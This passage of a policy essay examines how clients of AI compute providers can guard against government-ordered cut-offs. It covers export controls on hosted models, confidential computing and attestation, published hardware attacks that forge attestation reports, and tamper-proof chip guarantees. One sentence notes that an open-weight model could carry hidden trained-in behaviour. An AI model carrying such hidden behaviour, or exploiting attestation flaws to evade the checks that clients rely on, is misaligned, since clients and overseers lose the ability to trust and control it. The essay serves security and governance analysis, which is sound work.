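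Hegseth's wider ban was also never enforced against the suppliers in the 27 days before the March injunction suspended it. In May SpaceX, another large military contractor, rented Anthropic an entire data centre while the FASCSA designation was still in force, which suggests that it did not believe contractors were barred from dealing with Anthropic. A clear and lawful order to stop renting chips to the company would have been a much harder test for suppliers.

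The cloud companies followed the narrowest reading of the order that their lawyers could defend, which falls short of neutrality. Their clients still benefited, because a supplier can do a lot of damage by reading an order too broadly, as Microsoft may have done when it cut off the refiner Nayara. Anthropic was a far more valuable client than Nayara, and the government's demand had a much weaker legal basis.

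A client could ask for this treatment in its contract. The provider would promise to withdraw only what an order legally requires, to ask the government for clarification before acting if the order allows time, and to ignore announcements that have no legal force. A provider could keep this promise without breaking the law of its host state, whereas an unconditional promise of continuity could require it to break that law. The client would still lose its service if an order clearly applied to it.

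### The June export control

Suppliers have more difficulty interpreting an order narrowly when it concerns who may use a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including its American customers, and access returned later.

Americans lost the models too, although export controls are aimed at foreigners, because it is difficult to separate foreign users from American ones on a hosted service. Anthropic can see where a client's bill goes and roughly where a request comes from, but it can't tell from either the nationality of the person typing, who may be a Canadian engineer in Texas or an American on holiday in Spain.

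A client's staff may come from dozens of countries, and American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Claude also reaches many people through other companies' products. A coding tool might send requests to Anthropic from thousands of programmers under one account, and Anthropic would have to rely on the tool's maker to identify them.

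Checking all this properly could take weeks, and breaking an export control can bring severe penalties. Switching the models off for everyone is therefore the safest way for a company to comply at once, even if the order doesn't require it. The cloud companies had an easier job in the Pentagon dispute, because they already knew which of their accounts and contracts were for defence work.

Anthropic's shutdown was impartial in a narrow sense, since a bank in Ohio lost the same models as a ministry in Europe. Equal treatment protects a client from a provider that favours its rivals, but it doesn't help when the provider withdraws the service from everybody. Clients that had kept an older model ready as a fallback were better off than those that had already moved their work to the new ones.

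The Pentagon had complained that a private vendor could withhold technology it relied on. Foreign governments have stronger grounds for this complaint because they depend on both the vendor and Washington. The Pentagon was negotiating directly with Anthropic and could buy from other American companies if the talks failed. A foreign ministry took no part in talks between Anthropic and the US government, and switching to another American model would leave it exposed to the next directive from Washington.

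### What courts and promises could repair

Courts helped Anthropic, but slowly. Agencies began removing Claude within hours of the president's announcement. The first injunction took almost four weeks, and Lin's main ruling came exactly six months after the bans. She could declare the bans unlawful and forbid the government to enforce them, but she couldn't make customers come back, and her remedies did not include compensation for lost business.

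A large company with other customers could tolerate that delay, but in a two-day coup it would have made even the March injunction useless.

A foreign client would have fewer grounds than Anthropic had for a legal challenge if it were affected by an export control, because courts can review little of an export-control decision. Anthropic's constitutional claims were among its strongest in California, but they depended on rights that foreigners abroad generally don't have. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Lin suggested that Congress had left the usual hearing out of section 3252 because it expected most targets to be foreigners without a right to one.

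The client would usually have to hope that its provider sued the US government. Anthropic fought the Pentagon because its own business and reputation were at stake. A provider has less reason to fight for a foreign ministry, particularly if it needs the same officials to approve its next model.

A stronger contract would not have preserved access to the model. Suppose the assembly in the republic had been using Mythos 5 to defend its networks, under a contract that guaranteed continuity and was backed by a $45 billion bond at a foreign bank. When Anthropic disabled the model, the assembly might have had a claim to the money, unless the contract excused breaches required by law. But even if the bank had paid in full that night, the assembly would still have been without the model.

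A promise to go to court, like Microsoft's, would not have brought the model back that night either, and a promise of advance notice would not have helped if the provider had no warning. The provider could have offered an older model or helped the assembly move its work elsewhere, but only if the directive allowed it.

Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude already running on military systems, so the Pentagon could keep using them during its dispute with the company. Foreign clients that reached Fable 5 or Mythos 5 over the internet had no such copy to fall back on, and an export control can forbid the developer from sending them one.

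## What engineering can take out of a provider's hands

Engineering can give other clients some of the independence that the Pentagon got from running Claude on its own systems. It protects them much better against a provider reading or altering their work than against one favouring a rival or stopping the service.

### Reading a client's work

Cloud companies normally encrypt the files they store, but if they also hold the keys, they can unlock the files whenever a government orders them to. If a client instead keeps the master key on a device in its own building, the provider has only scrambled data to hand over. But if the president's soldiers occupy the room where a ministry keeps its device, they can read the ministry's files. Splitting the key among three officials in different cities, so that any two of them must cooperate to unlock the files, would make this harder.

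Client-held keys protect files only in storage. To work on a file, a machine has to unlock it, and whoever runs the machine can then normally read it. Confidential computing closes most of this gap. The processor walls off part of the machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's own software never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a client can check a distant machine before trusting it. Combined with client-held keys, the process goes roughly like this:

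1. The client chooses the software it wants to run and calculates its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The provider loads the software into the walled-off part of a machine.
3. The processor calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. The AI chip signs a report on its own state.
4. The client checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with its own. This check is called attestation.
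5. If everything matches, the client sends the key to its files in a form that only that machine can open.
6. The machine does the work, and the client's data and model stay protected in memory and on the links between chips.
7. If the machine restarts, it has to pass the check again before the client sends the key.

This protection has improved. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 chips left their own memory and the direct links between them unencrypted. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt both. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) points out that a client renting several Blackwell chips still can't check the software and settings that manage the connections between them.

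The client also has to trust the chip's maker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Crypto AG's customers had a similar problem, but outside researchers now look for flaws in such systems and publish what they find.

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that use a small device placed between a machine's memory and its slot. The equipment for one of them, TEE.fail, costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), while earlier work had put the figure at about $170,000. The attack can extract the secret key that a processor uses to sign its report that the machine is protected. An attacker with that key can run a client's work on an unprotected machine while the client's check still shows a protected one.

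*TEE Anchor* (2026) considers guarded data centres more resistant because someone has to install the device on the machine itself. Guards help a client that is worried about outside intruders, but not one that is worried about the provider, which owns the building and employs them. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also take over the machine's operating system, which the provider already runs.

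Chip makers don't claim to stop such physical attacks. Intel (2025) says they are outside the scope of its protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to a competing system, says the client has to trust whoever hosts the machine not to tamper with the hardware. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips using software alone.

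Confidential computing is still worth having because it keeps curious employees from reading clients' data and lets a provider that is ordered to hand over data truthfully reply that it can't read it. It doesn't stop a provider that is willing to tamper with its own machines or is forced to by its host state. Independent inspectors with seals and cameras could make secret tampering riskier, but the client would then have to trust the inspectors.

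Encryption also doesn't hide how much computing a client uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested this against clients that disguise their work, and the assembly could hide a surge by keeping all its chips constantly busy.

### Altering it

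Attestation also protects against unwanted changes. If the provider loads different software, the fingerprint no longer matches and the client withholds its key. The owner of a hosted model could use the same method to let clients confirm that they are still getting the version they tested, rather than a cheaper one or one retrained to refuse more requests.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the machine loaded the software the client expected. If the assembly approves a program with a hidden flaw, the check will pass every time. This problem recurs with each update, because each one changes the fingerprint. A client that inspects every update may run for weeks with known security holes, but accepting updates automatically lets whoever writes them alter the client's system.

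Attestation can't detect throttling either, because a provider can slow a service without touching the client's software.

### Favouring one client

None of this helps the assembly if the company rents all 5,000 spare chips to the president. To prevent that, the chips would have to enforce an agreed division. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the smaller processor, which could keep records, sign statements about what the chip had done, and block work that broke the rules.

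A chip's owner could make a binding commitment by locking in a set of rules for a fixed period. The owner couldn't remove the lock early, and others could verify that it was in place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how several parties could share control over changes to the rules. Each chip would hold a list of authorised parties and accept new rules only if enough of those parties had signed them.

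Before the election, the company in the republic could have set half of its spare chips to accept work only from the ministries and half only from the assembly. Suppose the president, the assembly, the company and an outside body each hold one signature:

- If any two signatures can change the rules, the president and the company can do it together.
- If a change needs all four, the president can block even an urgent security fix.
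- If a change needs three, the president and the company also have to persuade the outside body or the assembly.

Three is probably the best choice, though it gives the outside body the deciding vote whenever the company sides with one faction.

If somebody forced a case open, it would erase the chip's secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. If all 5,000 chips were disabled, the company would lose $200 million at $40,000 each, far less than the $45 billion bond in the earlier model. But the president would have no working chips, so the company would have no help to sell him. This is Schelling's method of giving up an option, and it works even if the president wins and controls the courts.

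The smaller processors could also expose favouritism by issuing signed receipts for each job. The company could add these up to show how much computing each account had received, without revealing its purpose. If the receipts accounted for the data centre's full capacity, none would be left for secret work.

Such rules have serious limits. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can't detect who really benefits from a job, so the president could get extra computing through a friendly bank's account. The rules also wouldn't cover ordinary chips, so the company could give the president some of those instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that ordinary chips will keep running for years.

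The provider could also cut the power to the assembly's half of the chips. The chips could perhaps be programmed so that the president's half ran only while the assembly's half did. Cutting off the assembly would then cut off both sides, so the provider would be abstaining rather than favouring the president. But the assembly could then stop the president's chips by unplugging its own.

Nobody has built the complete system. A prototype monitors a chip by measuring its power use. Tamper-responsive cases exist for small encryption devices, but engineers would have to adapt them to AI chips, which give off much more heat. Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining research into four projects, and their estimates total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. They think deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing machines.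 If manufacturers had to build them into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI work.

Those estimates date from April 2025. A year later, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing chips through hardware and still put built-in enforcement among the least mature.

### Stopping service

A chip maker has little control over chips it has already delivered, but an operating licence could change that. Petrie and colleagues explain that a chip's owner could block any stop signal sent to it. A reliable remote off-switch therefore has to make the chip stop unless it regularly receives a new licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026) concludes that the real authority over such chips belongs to whoever holds the key that signs the licences. If Washington alone held that key, a client that bought chips would be hardly more independent than one that rented them.

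The chips could also have a minimum set of permitted uses that nobody could revoke, such as running one approved model even without a licence. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. They also suggest that a developer could give another state permanent, private access to a model that the state couldn't copy or modify. This would be a very strong form of continuity, but nobody could withdraw the model if it later proved dangerous.

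Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects all built-in shut-off controls, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and comparing them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers might not buy chips that the US government could switch off. The objection is still a good one, particularly for a client that might end up in a dispute with that government. Requiring several signatures would stop one government from abusing the switch, but a flaw in the switch's design could let an attacker disable huge numbers of chips at once.

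But Nvidia has accepted more tracking. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional tool that estimates where a chip is from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia said in December 2026 that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use its tracking tool for US government audits.

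Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) explains that the act would require a way to locate exported chips but not a way to disable them. Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, plans to propose next year that advanced chips also verify a licence before going online, which would be very close to the switch Nvidia opposes.

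### Local clouds and local copies

A client that rents chips can make a cut-off less likely by using a separately operated regional cloud. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's cloud software in French data centres. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Germany has local managers and staff, but Amazon owns it.

Suppose the US government ordered both American companies to stop serving a French ministry. Amazon could tell its subsidiary to close the account, and the German managers would have to decide whether to obey. Microsoft doesn't run Bleu's data centres, so it would probably have to pressure Bleu by withholding updates and support. Microsoft has promised to arrange for European partners to take over if it loses in court, but a company that has already run the service for years is much more likely to keep it running in a crisis.

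Holding a copy of an open-weight model also protects the client from the model's owner, because the client can run it for as long as it has working chips. It would not lose the model overnight, as users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. If the assembly owned its 500 chips, it could run 62 copies.

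The copy would probably be less capable than the best hosted models and would fall further behind over time. Its developer could also have trained hidden behaviour into it, which nobody yet knows how to detect reliably.

Local control mostly delays the client's dependence on its original suppliers:

- Updates are usually the first problem, because a cloud that stops receiving security fixes can become unsafe within months.
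- Spare parts run out more slowly. If 5% of the assembly's chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would still have about 387 of its 500 after five years.
- New chips are the hardest to find elsewhere, since *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the most advanced ones come essentially from Nvidia's designs and the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC.
- Staff can leave within days. American suppliers pulled engineers out of Chinese chip factories in October 2022 after a new US export rule.

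### Spare capacity under another government

The table compares what each measure can do against a provider.

| Measure | Reading | Altering | Favouring a rival | Stopping service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-held keys | Protect stored files | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Confidential computing | Prevents it unless someone attacks the machine | Reveals changes to the loaded software | No protection | No protection |
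| Hardware-enabled guarantees, if built | Could prevent it | Could require several parties to approve changes | Could enforce agreed shares | Could rule out a remote off-switch, but not a power cut |
| Separately operated regional cloud | Local operator may still read | Local operator may still alter | Local operator may still favour others | Can outlast a foreign cut-off for a time |
| Model copy on the client's own chips | Keeps the work in-house | Client controls changes | Protects existing capacity only | Runs while the chips and power last |
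| Spare capacity under another jurisdiction | No protection | No protection | Provides an alternative | Replaces the lost service |

Encryption limits a provider's ability to read or alter a client's work, but it can't keep the computers running. A client that rents its computing therefore needs a second provider, which should be under a different government's jurisdiction.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a client has three American providers and each has an independent 10% chance of cutting it off in a given year. The chance that all three do so in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that Washington orders all three to cut the client off, the chance of losing all three rises to 5% plus 0.1% of the remaining 95%, or about 5.1%.

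Adding a fourth American provider would hardly help, but adding a foreign one would help a lot, even if its own government had the same 5% chance of ordering a cut-off.

| Providers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| Three American, if no shared order were possible | 0.1% |
| Three American | 5.1% |
| Four American | 5.0% |
| One American and one foreign | 2.1% |
| Two American and one foreign | 0.9% |

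Two providers under different governments are therefore safer than four under the same one. The calculation assumes the two governments act independently, which is optimistic if they are allies. For example, the United States and the European Union both imposed sanctions on Russia within days of its invasion of Ukraine.

The backup also has to be ready. Renting a second set of 500 chips would double the assembly's yearly bill of about $13 million. Keeping 100 chips for its most urgent work would add about $2.6 million a year, but the assembly would also need to keep up-to-date copies of its data there and test its software on those chips in advance. Otherwise, it might still be moving files when a two-day coup ended.

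A foreign provider probably uses American chips too. For now, losing the chipmaker's support would harm the provider only slowly, because the chips would keep working. But if every advanced chip needed a regularly renewed American licence, one refusal could stop all of a client's providers, whatever country they were in. If the chance of such a refusal were 5%, the client's risk of losing all its providers would again be at least 5%.
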